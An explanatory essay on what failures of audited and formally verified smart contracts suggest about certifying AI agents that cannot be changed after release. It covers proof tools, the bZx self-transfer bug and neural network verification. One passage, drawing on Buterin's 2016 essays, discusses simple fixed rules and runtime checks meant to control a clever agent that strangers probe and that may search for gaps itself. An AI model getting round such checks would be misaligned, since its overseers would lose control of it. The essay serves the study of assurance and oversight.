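# What failures of audited and formally verified smart contracts suggest about certifying AI agents that cannot be changed after release

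## Immutable contracts, fixed AI agents and the origin of the comparison

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when anyone calls it. Developers often release contracts that nobody can alter afterwards, so they try to establish beforehand that the code is safe. They pay outside experts to review it and sometimes have properties of it proved mathematically. Thieves have nonetheless emptied contracts that had passed reviews, including some that came with proofs. Developers of some AI systems may likewise have to vouch for a system's behaviour before release, with no way of correcting it later. Smart contracts provide about ten years of public evidence on how well such advance assurance works.

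### Smart contracts and immutability

A blockchain is a ledger stored on thousands of independent computers, each of which keeps a copy. No single operator controls it, so nobody can quietly rewrite past entries or shut other people out. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, stores these programs on its ledger alongside balances. Each contract has its own address and can hold money. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page for newcomers on the Ethereum website, compares a contract to a vending machine, which gives the product to any customer who puts in the right amount, without a shopkeeper having to agree to the sale. A parent could, for example, lock up savings for a child in a contract that pays out only after a set date and rejects any earlier request, whoever makes it.

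A contract is immutable if nobody, including its developers, can change its code after deployment, the step that places it on the blockchain. Ethereum contracts are immutable by default, and many users want them that way because depositing money under terms that a developer can rewrite requires trusting the developer. If the code is immutable, the terms stay the same as when the depositor first read them. Ethereum's developers call this property "trustlessness".

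Immutability also makes mistakes permanent. *Neuroforger* (2026), a paper on checking contracts with language models, raises this problem along with the fact that anyone can call the code on a public blockchain, often without permission. A flaw that nobody can patch is therefore exposed to everyone who might profit from it. According to *Smart contract security*, Ethereum's guide for developers, victims can rarely recover what a thief takes.

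Developers can give up immutability by making a contract upgradeable, which lets whoever holds a designated key or wins a vote replace its logic. In the common design, one contract keeps the users' balances and forwards every call to a separate contract containing the logic. To upgrade, the key holder deploys new logic and changes the forwarding address. Depositors must then trust whoever controls upgrades not to abuse that power. *General Philosophy*, a chapter of an early handbook for Ethereum developers, assumes that any non-trivial contract contains errors, and recommends an upgrade path so that they can be repaired. It adds that upgrade machinery brings complexity and new places to attack, so a simple contract with a short life, such as one that sells tokens for a few weeks, may be safer without it.

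### What testing, audits and proofs can conclude

Testing means running a program on sample inputs and checking the results. A passed test shows only that the program behaved correctly on those samples, and a contract usually accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Security Alliance, a group that publishes security guidance for the industry, gives the example of a function that takes a 128-bit number and fails only when the number is 99. To find the bug, a tester would have to pick 99 out of more than 10^38 possible values, and a tool that feeds in random numbers might never reach it.

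An audit is a time-limited review of code by outside experts, usually with testing tools. It lists the problems they found in one version of the code but does not prove that there are no others. Certora (2022) reported that its tools had found major vulnerabilities even after extensive audits. Certora sells a proving tool for contracts, so it has an interest in stressing the limits of audits. But Ethereum's developer guide, which is not promoting a product, also says that audits will not catch every bug and that developers should treat an audit as one more round of review.

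Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a model of a program obeys a stated property for every input the model covers. The model is a mathematical description of what the program does. One example of a property is that nobody can ever send more tokens than they own. A property that must hold before and after every operation is called an invariant, and a program's specification is the full set of properties it must obey. A proof covers all senders and all amounts without running the program, unlike a test, which tries one sender and one amount.

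That is a far stronger conclusion than a test or an audit can give, but it covers only the properties in the specification, a limit that Certora states in a disclaimer attached to its reports. If the specification omits a property, the proof can succeed while the contract remains open to theft. A developer may then wrongly believe that the code has no bugs. Ethereum's page *Formal verification of smart contracts* lists this danger among the method's drawbacks, along with the skilled labour it takes and the fact that no tool can decide every property of every program.

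Contracts nevertheless suit formal verification unusually well. The Ethereum project hired Yoichi Hirai as a formal verification engineer in September 2016. Reitwiessner (2016) reported in *Dev Update* that Hirai took the job because he thought the profession made sense only in the rare case where the thing to verify follows short, simple rules and carries a lot of value. An AI agent might well carry as much value as a contract, but a neural network, with its millions or billions of learned numbers, does not follow short, simple rules.

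The word "verified" can mislead newcomers. Developers write contracts in a readable language, usually Solidity, and a compiler translates this source code into bytecode, the machine-level instructions that the blockchain stores and runs. A developer can then submit the source code to Etherscan, the most widely used website for browsing the Ethereum ledger. Etherscan recompiles the code and labels the contract "Verified" if the result matches the bytecode at the contract's address. This check is useful because a dishonest developer could otherwise display harmless code and deploy something else. The match doesn't show that the program is safe, and Sourcify, a similar service, warns its users of this in *What is source code verification?*

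Comments and variable names do not appear in the instructions that run, so a malicious developer can publish source code with deceptive comments and still pass the comparison, as *Verifying smart contracts* explains. A stricter check closes this gap by also comparing a fingerprint of the original source files, but most developers do not keep the file it needs.

### AI agents and fixed policies

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, for example by calling software tools. Its policy here means the mapping from what it observes to what it does, not written rules about how it should behave. A contract also has such a mapping, which anyone who can read code can follow line by line. An agent's mapping is much harder to inspect, and its inputs are more varied. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts blockchain machinery, which follows a protocol, with agents that revise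 their plans, interpret ordinary language, look things up with outside tools, and choose whom to deal with.

The behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends partly on the model's weights, which are the learned numbers in its neural network. It also depends on the instructions, the standing text in which a developer describes the model's job and how to do it, and on the ordinary software around the model. That software determines which tools the model can call, how much of its earlier work it receives as input and what happens to its output. A developer can freeze any of these and keep changing the rest.

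An AI agent can get worse while its weights stay the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that the weights had not changed. Anthropic traced the trouble partly to a new default for how much effort the model put into reasoning. Another cause was a sentence added to the instructions on 16 April to make answers shorter, which hurt the quality of the code and which Anthropic withdrew four days later. The third was a bug in the surrounding software, which Willison (2026) highlighted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than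 an hour, but the software went on clearing it at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. A certificate covering only the weights would have remained accurate throughout, but it would have been of little use to those users.

A fixed policy is one whose weights and instructions the developer cannot change after release. Most agents today do not have one, because the companies that run them control the servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, separates "intelligence autonomy" from "execution autonomy." Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can still switch off the machine they run on. No administrator can stop an immutable contract, though it has no intelligence.

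Policies become fixed when developers give up that control. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people download. The parallel with immutable contracts is still imperfect, because anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, while nobody can edit the contract. Some developers have also begun to place agents on blockchain infrastructure. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), even the person who deployed such an agent cannot extract the keys from this infrastructure. Many more agents with changeable policies already use contracts, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino, 2025) describes this combination as a source of new kinds of harm.

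A fixed policy maps observations to actions in the same way after release, but the observations change. An agent may therefore do something next year that it never did in testing, because it meets a situation the testers never tried. Contracts can also behave in new ways, because their balances and callers change from one minute to the next.

### Buterin's two essays of 2016

The comparison between contracts and AI goes back to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published on 19 June, responded to the theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, and to a list of smaller failures. In one, a casino drew its random numbers from a seed that anyone could read. In another, a naming mistake let strangers make themselves the owner of a contract. Buterin proposed that every such theft or loss is a difference between implementation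 and intent. The blockchain had run the code as written, and if that code had matched what everybody meant, the money taken would have been a donation rather than a theft.

On this definition, security depends on intent, and Buterin thought intent too complex for anyone to write down in full. He took the idea from AI safety researchers, who use the term "complexity of value" to mean that people care about so many things that any list of them will miss some case. In his example, a superintelligent AI ordered to cure cancer finds that it can get rid of the last cases by wiping out humanity. If it is told to do so without killing anyone, it freezes everyone instead. Contracts have the same problem. Suppose a fund's rule says that nobody may take 10,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. The members may have approved a payment of that size for valuable work, so the rule needs an exception for approved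 payments. But somebody may have manipulated the approval, so the rule also needs a definition of manipulation.

Buterin concluded that nobody can prove "fairness" as a theorem, and that a list of fairness claims might grow long enough to contain its own bugs. He suggested instead proving narrower statements, for example that anyone who sends one kind of token to an exchange contract will get either the desired amount of another kind or a full refund. He also wanted other defences, including standard components and waiting periods. He still held to the definition in February 2026, when, according to ForkLog, he described the goal of security as keeping a system's behaviour close to its user's intent.

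On 4 July, two weeks after the first essay, Buterin (2016) made the connection explicit in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. He argued that both communities want to govern something complex and clever with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible". The clever party is the AI for safety researchers, and for contract designers it is the crowd of people who use the contract and look for ways to profit from it. He illustrated the difference in scale with rough numbers, describing contract design as agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000.

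Buterin also said that nobody can prove honesty in general, because a definition of honesty runs into the same complexity of value. But a designer can prove that a certain kind of action will take at least seven days, or that it cannot happen for 48 hours once a fund's curators, people with limited emergency powers, have voted to block it. These proofs involve only time and vote counts, which a program can represent exactly, and the delays give people time to judge intent themselves. Buterin noted that a rescue of The DAO's money was possible only because the fund's own rules imposed long delays. He claimed less for AI, saying that proofs might rule out simple bugs in a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training, where a mistake could give some unwanted behaviour an enormous score.

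*From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, a later post on the forum of the Ethereum research group Flashbots, takes his question as the starting point for a programme of work on blockchains and AI alignment. The comparison is different when the AI agent itself cannot be changed. In Buterin's essay, a simple contract controls a clever AI. An agent with a fixed policy has features of both. It is frozen like a contract and exposed to strangers who search for inputs that will turn it against its owner, but it may also do some searching of its own. The record of smart contracts is therefore most relevant to the risks of being frozen and exposed, and to any fixed rules that a developer puts around an agent, such as a runtime check, a separate program that allows or blocks each action before it happens. It is much less informative about what a clever agent will do inside those rules.

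Assurance given before a contract or an agent is released depends on four things, and a failure in any one of them can be enough to cause a loss. The first is the property being checked, which may be true of the program and still not be what people needed. The second is the surroundings, meaning the other programs, users and sources of information that the proof had to make assumptions about. The third is the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be right without proving it, such as the compiler, the hardware, the cryptography and the people who hold the keys. The fourth is the time after release, when attackers keep learning but the certified program doesn't change.

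## How a contract is proved to obey a rule

To prove that a contract obeys a rule, someone must first write the rule exactly enough for a computer to check. "Deposits are safe" is too vague, but "When Bob deposits money, Alice's balance stays the same" is exact enough. Certora uses a similar rule to explain its proving tool, the Certora Prover. The user describes the state before the call (Alice has some balance x), the call (Bob deposits some amount) and what must be true afterwards (Alice still has x). The rule must hold for every possible value of x and of the deposit.

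The tool translates the contract's bytecode and the property into a single logical formula that can be true only if some starting state and input make the contract break the property. A solver, a general-purpose program for logic and arithmetic, then searches for values that make the formula true. For example, a solver can answer x = 3 when given x × x > 4, and it can prove that no value satisfies x × x + 1 < 0 without trying numbers one by one.

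If the solver finds values, they form a counterexample, a starting state and input that break the property. The tool converts them back into accounts and amounts so a developer can see what went wrong. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before doing either, and whether the property holds remains unknown.

A contract may receive millions of calls, too many for a proof to follow one by one. To prove an invariant, it is enough to show that it holds at deployment and that any single call that starts with it true also ends with it true. No sequence of calls can then break it. The check on single calls covers every state in which the invariant holds, including states the contract can never reach, so the solver may return a counterexample that cannot happen in practice. The user then has to add conditions that rule out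 the impossible state, and prove those as well.

### A transfer from an account to itself

Suppose a transfer function first reads the sender's and the receiver's balances. It then writes the sender's balance minus x, and finally the receiver's balance plus x. Here is what happens when Alice, who has 10 coins, sends 10 to Bob, who has 5, and what happens when she sends 10 to herself:

| Step | Alice pays Bob | Alice pays herself |
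|---|---|---|
| Read the sender's balance | 10 | 10 |
| Read the receiver's balance | 5 | 10 |
| Write the sender's balance minus 10 | Alice has 0 | Alice has 0 |
| Write the receiver's balance plus 10 | Bob has 15 | Alice has 20 |
| Sum of balances, before and after | 15 and 15 | 10 and 20 |

When Alice pays herself, the last write replaces the one before it, and she ends up with 10 coins that nobody paid in.

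The invariant "the sum of balances never changes" exposes the error. Let S be the sum before a transfer of x, and S′ the sum after it. If the accounts differ, S′ = S − x + x = S, and the invariant holds. If they are the same account, its balance goes from b to b + x, so S′ = S + x, which breaks the invariant for any x above zero. The solver must consider this case because the property doesn't require the sender and receiver to be different accounts. A developer can fix the function by reading the receiver's balance after the first write instead of before it. A transfer to oneself then writes b − x, reads b − x and writes b.

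Most contracts don't store the sum of all balances, so Certora's users can define it as a "ghost", an extra quantity that exists only in the proof.

In September 2020 a thief used this bug against bZx, a lending service that issued interest-bearing tokens. The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million* put the loss at $8.1 million in five currencies. Marc Thalen, an engineer who noticed the bug, tried it with $100 and ended up with a claim on $200. The audit firms Peckshield and Certik had reviewed bZx's code without finding the bug. The thief returned the money after getting caught. bZx also paused the tokens and repaired them, which the developers of an immutable contract cannot do.

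A simple test that sent money from an account to itself would have caught the error. But *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (2022) points out that a tester would write that test only after suspecting the problem. Checking the invariant doesn't require that suspicion. The paper's tests made random calls to a version of the bZx token and checked the sum of balances after each one, except where a call was meant to create or destroy tokens. They found the self-transfer error without a proof, so the discovery depended mostly on having the right invariant to check. A proof would have been more useful after the repair, to establish that no other transfer changes the sum.

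### Simplifications that make proofs feasible

Real contracts are usually too complicated for a solver to handle exactly, so the user, or the tool by default, replaces the difficult parts with something simpler. Certora warns in *Prover Approximations* that some of these replacements can cause the prover to miss real bugs.

Arithmetic is one difficulty. Solvers work well on expressions such as x × 3, but badly on x × y, where both numbers are unknown, and financial contracts multiply and divide unknown numbers all the time. Hozzová, Bendík and colleagues (2024), in *Overapproximation of Non-Linear Integer Arithmetic for Smart Contract Verification*, give the example of a fund that pays out in proportion to shares and rounds down. If the fund has 2 shares and 3 coins, the owner of both shares can withdraw 3 coins. If somebody else first buys a share at the rounded-down price of 1 coin, the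 fund has 3 shares and 4 coins, and the original two shares are worth 8/3 coins, which rounds down to 2. A new purchase can lower an existing holder's payout but never raise it. None of the four solvers the researchers tried could prove this in five minutes.

They made more progress with a looser formula. One method replaces multiplication with an unknown operation and gives the solver only some facts about it, such as that the order of the factors doesn't matter. Another lets whole numbers take fractional values and adds limits on the rounding error. Both formulas allow everything the real contract can do and some things it cannot, which Certora calls an overapproximation. A proof that the looser formula allows no violation therefore also holds for the contract. But a violation it does allow may be one the contract cannot produce, so the method cannot establish that a bug is real. With fractional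 values, two of the solvers proved the property about the fund.

Hozzová and colleagues also tested the methods on problems with difficult arithmetic from contracts that Certora was checking for customers. They first removed the problems with known counterexamples. In one set of 246, at least one solver settled 52 in their original form within 300 seconds. The unknown-operation method settled 11 of the others, and the fractional method settled 14. More than two thirds of the set remained unsettled. These problems were unusually hard, but a customer who wants a pricing formula proved may well have one of them.

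Users can also replace a whole function with a summary, a short description of what the function returns. The proof is still valid if the summary allows everything the function can do, but otherwise it does not cover the missing behaviour. Certora's tool can check a summary against the real function, but users may skip that check. After thieves robbed the exchange Balancer in 2025, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) acknowledged that simplified arithmetic had made proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors.

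Loops are difficult because the prover may be unable to determine how many times they will run. Provers usually handle this by copying out the loop's instructions a fixed number of times. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) calls this method incomplete but practical. The Certora Prover makes one copy unless the user asks for more. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* illustrates the risk with a function that counts up to n and returns n. The false property "the result is always less than 5" fails only if the loop runs at least five times. With two copies, the default setting warns the user that some inputs need more repetitions. The "optimistic" setting ignores those inputs, so the false property passes. Certora still considers this setting useful because it lets users confirm that the function returns n for small n.

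Contracts also call other contracts, whose code may be unknown or not yet written. The safest assumption is that such a call can change anything, including the balances of the contract under proof. But this discards everything the prover had established before the call, and it often causes false alarms, because outsiders can change those balances only through the contract's own functions. According to Certora's *The Methods Block*, the default for most unknown calls is a weaker assumption, that the outside contract can change everything except the contract under proof. This default assumes that reentrancy, in which the outside contract calls back before the first call has finished, cannot happen, yet thieves have used reentrancy to empty contracts. Under another common setting, the proof covers only calls to outside contracts that the user has supplied.

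Proofs of the same property for two contracts can therefore differ greatly in strength. A buyer who sees only the property cannot tell whether the proof covered long loops or hostile outside contracts, because that information is in the settings.

### What each kind of tool asks of its user

Solver-based provers such as Certora's require the least mathematics from the user, who writes properties and starts the tool. If the contract is simple enough, the tool checks them without further help. Solidity's compiler includes a small prover of this type. According to Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, this prover assumes the conditions a developer marks "require" and tries to prove those marked "assert".

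When the solver runs out of time, the user has to bound loops, write summaries or split the problem, and sometimes rewrite the contract itself. Georgiou, in *Designing Solidity Contracts That Don't Fight Formal Verification*, lists code that makes verification harder, including functions that calculate and store values in one step, low-level instructions that hide what they store, and contracts that call each other in a circle. She advises teams to avoid such code from the start. For an existing function that mixes two kinds of arithmetic, she suggests writing a version in separate stages, proving properties of each stage, and then proving that the new version always gives the same result as the old one. The last step is needed because the contract will still run the old version.

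The K framework takes more specialised skill. An engineer first defines a programming language or a machine mathematically, and K's prover works from that definition. KEVM is a K definition of the Ethereum virtual machine, the part of Ethereum's software that executes bytecode. Its user has to describe what each stretch of bytecode should do and supply an invariant for every loop. These descriptions may refer to exact positions in the bytecode, so the user may have to revise them after each recompilation.

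With a proof assistant such as Lean, the user has to supply the proof as well as the property. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so readers needn't trust whoever wrote the proof. The proofs are long. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) uses 15,221 lines of Lean for a contract of 3,124 bytes, and 95,581 lines for a trading contract of 11,293 bytes.

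Until recently, most projects could not have managed that much writing. AI agents wrote nearly all of Baek's proofs, which cover eight programs, in fifteen days, though they had months of earlier work to build on. Baek spent an estimated 60 to 75 hours directing them, and the share of AI subscription fees for that period came to about $235. Baek still had to make sure that each statement meant what it should, and found this the main difficulty. An earlier statement about the trading contract had matched outside contracts' answers to the wrong calls, so a withdrawal could have used the wrong balances. Baek repaired it, but found no satisfactory way to make sure that no similar mistakes remained, and had not read every underlying definition.

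### The Ethereum deposit contract

The verification of Ethereum's deposit contract is one of the best examples of a proof that worked. People become validators, who help run the Ethereum network, by sending ether as security to this contract, which records each deposit. Validators could not withdraw their ether through the contract, and a mistake in its records could have cost them their deposits. The Ethereum Foundation hired the company Runtime Verification to verify the contract with K.

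The contract summarises all deposits in a Merkle tree. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each deposit, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. A change to any deposit would change the root. The tree has room for 2^32 deposits, about 4.3 billion, and rebuilding the whole tree for every new deposit would be far too expensive, so the contract recalculates only the 32 steps from the new deposit up to the root, using a few hashes it has kept.

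This shortcut is hard to follow, but the right answer is simply the root that rebuilding the whole tree would give. The engineers proved that the shortcut always gives that root, and then that the bytecode carries out the shortcut correctly. The contract has only about 100 lines of source code, but the specification of its bytecode ran to about 1,000 lines and the whole job took seven person-weeks. For an AI agent that negotiates purchases, there is no slow but reliable procedure that gives the right answer to compare against.

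The work turned up several bugs before release:

- If deposits had filled the tree completely, the contract would have returned the root of an empty tree. This could not have happened in practice, because each deposit had to be at least 1 ether and fewer than 130 million ether existed. The engineers had read the code and thought it correct. They discovered the mistake when their proof would not go through, as they recount in Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Contract (Part I)*. The contract now leaves the last place empty.
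- The contract accepted some badly formed deposits and recorded garbage, so a user whose software made a mistake could have lost the money. The developers added a checksum, which lets the contract reject such deposits.
- One function returned a value in the wrong format because of a fault in the compiler.
- The bytecode set aside a fixed amount of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, for certain operations. If a later version of Ethereum had raised the price of those operations, every deposit would have failed.

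The engineers missed the gas problem at first because they had specified the contract only for the version of Ethereum then in use. The contract's developers noticed the gap late in the project, when they read the specification. The prover could not have found it alone, because the specification did not yet require the contract to keep working after price changes.

Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* covers only what happens within a single transaction. Its proof also assumes that KEVM, the K prover and the specification are correct. The engineers did parts of the argument about the algorithm by hand. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny*, a separate 2021 study, checked the algorithm again with a different proving tool.

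The contract went live in October 2020. By 7 October 2026 it had received 2,565,727 deposits, and every validator on Ethereum's main network had entered through it. Baek mentions no theft from it in a detailed account. But Baek also found that the K proofs covered an earlier version in another language and a build from an earlier compiler release, not the exact bytecode on the ledger.

Baek has now proved in Lean that, after a fresh deployment of that bytecode and any number of valid blocks, the contract's records contain exactly the deposits people made, in the right order. An earlier set of Baek's theorems did not apply to the real network because it assumed something false about other contracts that Ethereum runs in every block. The current theorems rest on an assumption that Baek checked against the real network, but they cover only the versions of Ethereum's rules in force since May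 2025. To connect them to the live contract, somebody would have to rebuild its records from all the past deposits and compare the result with the records it holds, which Baek has not done.

Ethereum has also changed how it uses the contract, although the contract's code is the same as in 2020. Since May 2025 the network has read new deposits from the log entries that the contract produces, without checking them against the root. It therefore depends on the full list of entries matching the full list of deposits. The engineers had verified the log entry for a single deposit, and so has Baek, but nobody has yet fully proved that the two lists match.

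## How a trained neural network is proved to obey a rule

The engineers who verified Ethereum's deposit contract could read its source code and describe what each stretch of bytecode was supposed to do. Nobody can do this for a neural network's weights, because an individual weight usually has no purpose that anyone could write down. A developer chooses the number of layers and how they connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples. If a proof attempt turns up an error, the developer has no faulty line to correct, and has to retrain the network and start the proof again.

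In other ways a simple network is easier to handle than a contract, because it has no loops, keeps no balances and calls no outside code. It passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

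### Bounding the output

Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set of safe outputs, the standard question is whether f(x) is in the safe set for every x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that checkers, like contract provers, search for a counterexample, which here is an input in X with an unsafe output.

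In most published work, X is one example and small variations of it. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a cat. X then contains every image in which each pixel is within a small distance ε of its original value, and the safe outputs are those that give "cat" the highest score. A proof of this property, called local robustness, covers a vast number of images, but they all look like that one photograph. Nobody can use a checker to verify the network on all pictures of cats, because nobody has defined exactly which images those are.

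A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the checking works. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method on such a network. Changing the sign of one weight in that network gives neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) and output y = a + b. Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The network obeys this rule because y is the absolute value of x, which can't exceed 1 in that range.

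The cheapest way to check it is to work out a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. These ranges are called interval bounds. The table gives them for all of X, and then for its two halves separately:

| Quantity | x from −1 to 1 | x from 0 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| b = ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y = a + b | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

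For the whole of X, the method concludes that y is at most 2, which is true but too loose to prove the rule. The bound is loose because a reaches 1 only at x = 1 and b only at x = −1, but interval bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same x. The checker hasn't found a violation either, so its answer is "unknown". It can prove the rule by splitting X at zero. In each half, one of the neurons is always 0, so y is at most 1, and the two halves together cover every case.

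The checker could also have kept track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1. The x cancels, and the rule follows without splitting. The lines are approximations (at x = 0 the first allows a value of 0.5 where the neuron gives 0), and the gaps between the lines and the true values build up in a deep network. Leading checkers therefore start with lines and split the problem into cases when the lines are too loose to prove the rule, a procedure called branch and bound.

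Interval bounds get much looser as a network gets deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them instead of line bounds in parts of some networks that read handwritten digits. This hardly changed the final bounds for a network with two layers, but it changed them by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were all still true, but one that is off by hundreds will rarely prove anything useful. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such approximations can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

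### The aircraft networks of 2017

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022). Each network receives five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five options: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or carry on because the way is clear.

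These networks became the field's standard test after Katz and colleagues proved several properties of them, including that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that it never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Here X is a range of positions and speeds that people chose because it matters to pilots, so the result is more useful than one about inputs near a single example.

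Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 in a single layer. Each neuron can be in one of two states, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids listing them. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs don't produce an answer.

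Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Typical networks may still be feasible to check, just as people use solvers on contracts despite the same kind of worst case.

### What checkers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their checkers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen checkers, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers had Claude Code write in two months, came second with 3,108.

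These are some of the winner's results:

| What the network does | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Same class for everything in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits not exceeded by more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
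| Labels small images, with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Labels small images, with an older design | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Labels photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu questions took days to answer, and a few runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 in under two minutes each. A quarter of the properties were false, so the prototype does not always give the advice its examiners wanted.

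The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the winner proved everything it was asked to prove about VGG-16. If X is small enough, most ReLUs stay in the same state throughout it, so few need to be split. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input. Solvers also fail on financial contracts when two unknowns are multiplied. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and they labelled about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

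One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this result may not be reliable. Ladner and colleagues point out that a wrong answer of "proved" would probably go undetected, because the people who set the questions had removed nearly all the cases with a counterexample. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

Training a network with verification in mind makes proofs easier but reduces the network's accuracy somewhat. A network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labelled 84% of its test images correctly, and the checker could prove for 66% that no such change would alter the correct label. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, only about 3% of the range, labelled 57% correctly, and the checker could prove this for 35%.

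The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to what a chatbot developer might want. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model, about which nobody has proved anything, first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The checker then examines the smallest box containing the lists for a set of paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and some of the 662 counterexamples may be points in the box that match no sentence.

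The competition also includes networks designed to be hard to verify. A hundred of them encode logic puzzles of the type used to prove that verifying a network is NP-complete, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them. Harder puzzles exist, but a theorem about the worst case is evidently a poor guide to which networks a checker can handle.

All these results concern the network as a mathematical function, and most checkers treat its arithmetic as exact although computers round.

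### From small transformers to language models

Some researchers try to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. They wanted to prove that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Trying every input gives the exact share but soon takes too much computation. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are already about 17 million lists to try.

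If researchers know which parts of the network compare numbers and which copy the largest to the output, they can cover many inputs with one argument. This makes the proof shorter, but the share of correct answers it guarantees is usually lower than the true share. The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was many small errors with no recognisable pattern. The proof had to assume the worst about each error, so they added up.

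*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects, and obtained better guarantees from a better explanation of how these networks work. With five objects there are only 14,400 possible inputs. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models has been writing these proofs by hand. Programs that write proofs may well remove that bottleneck, since AI agents have sped up proofs about contracts, but a person or program must still find an explanation of the network that is accurate enough to use. If strangers can talk to an agent, a guarantee that it is right on 99.9% of inputs also offers little protection, because an attacker may be able to choose from the other 0.1%.

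Current language models are far larger. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a checker for them, notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of such models infeasible because of their scale. The paper used models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. The largest has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16 and nearly a million times as many as the competition's transformers. Memory is also an obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons needs 4 gigabytes before the checker stores any bounds. They halved peak memory use by splitting the work between two processors. More hardware can solve the memory problem, but it helps much less with the number of cases.

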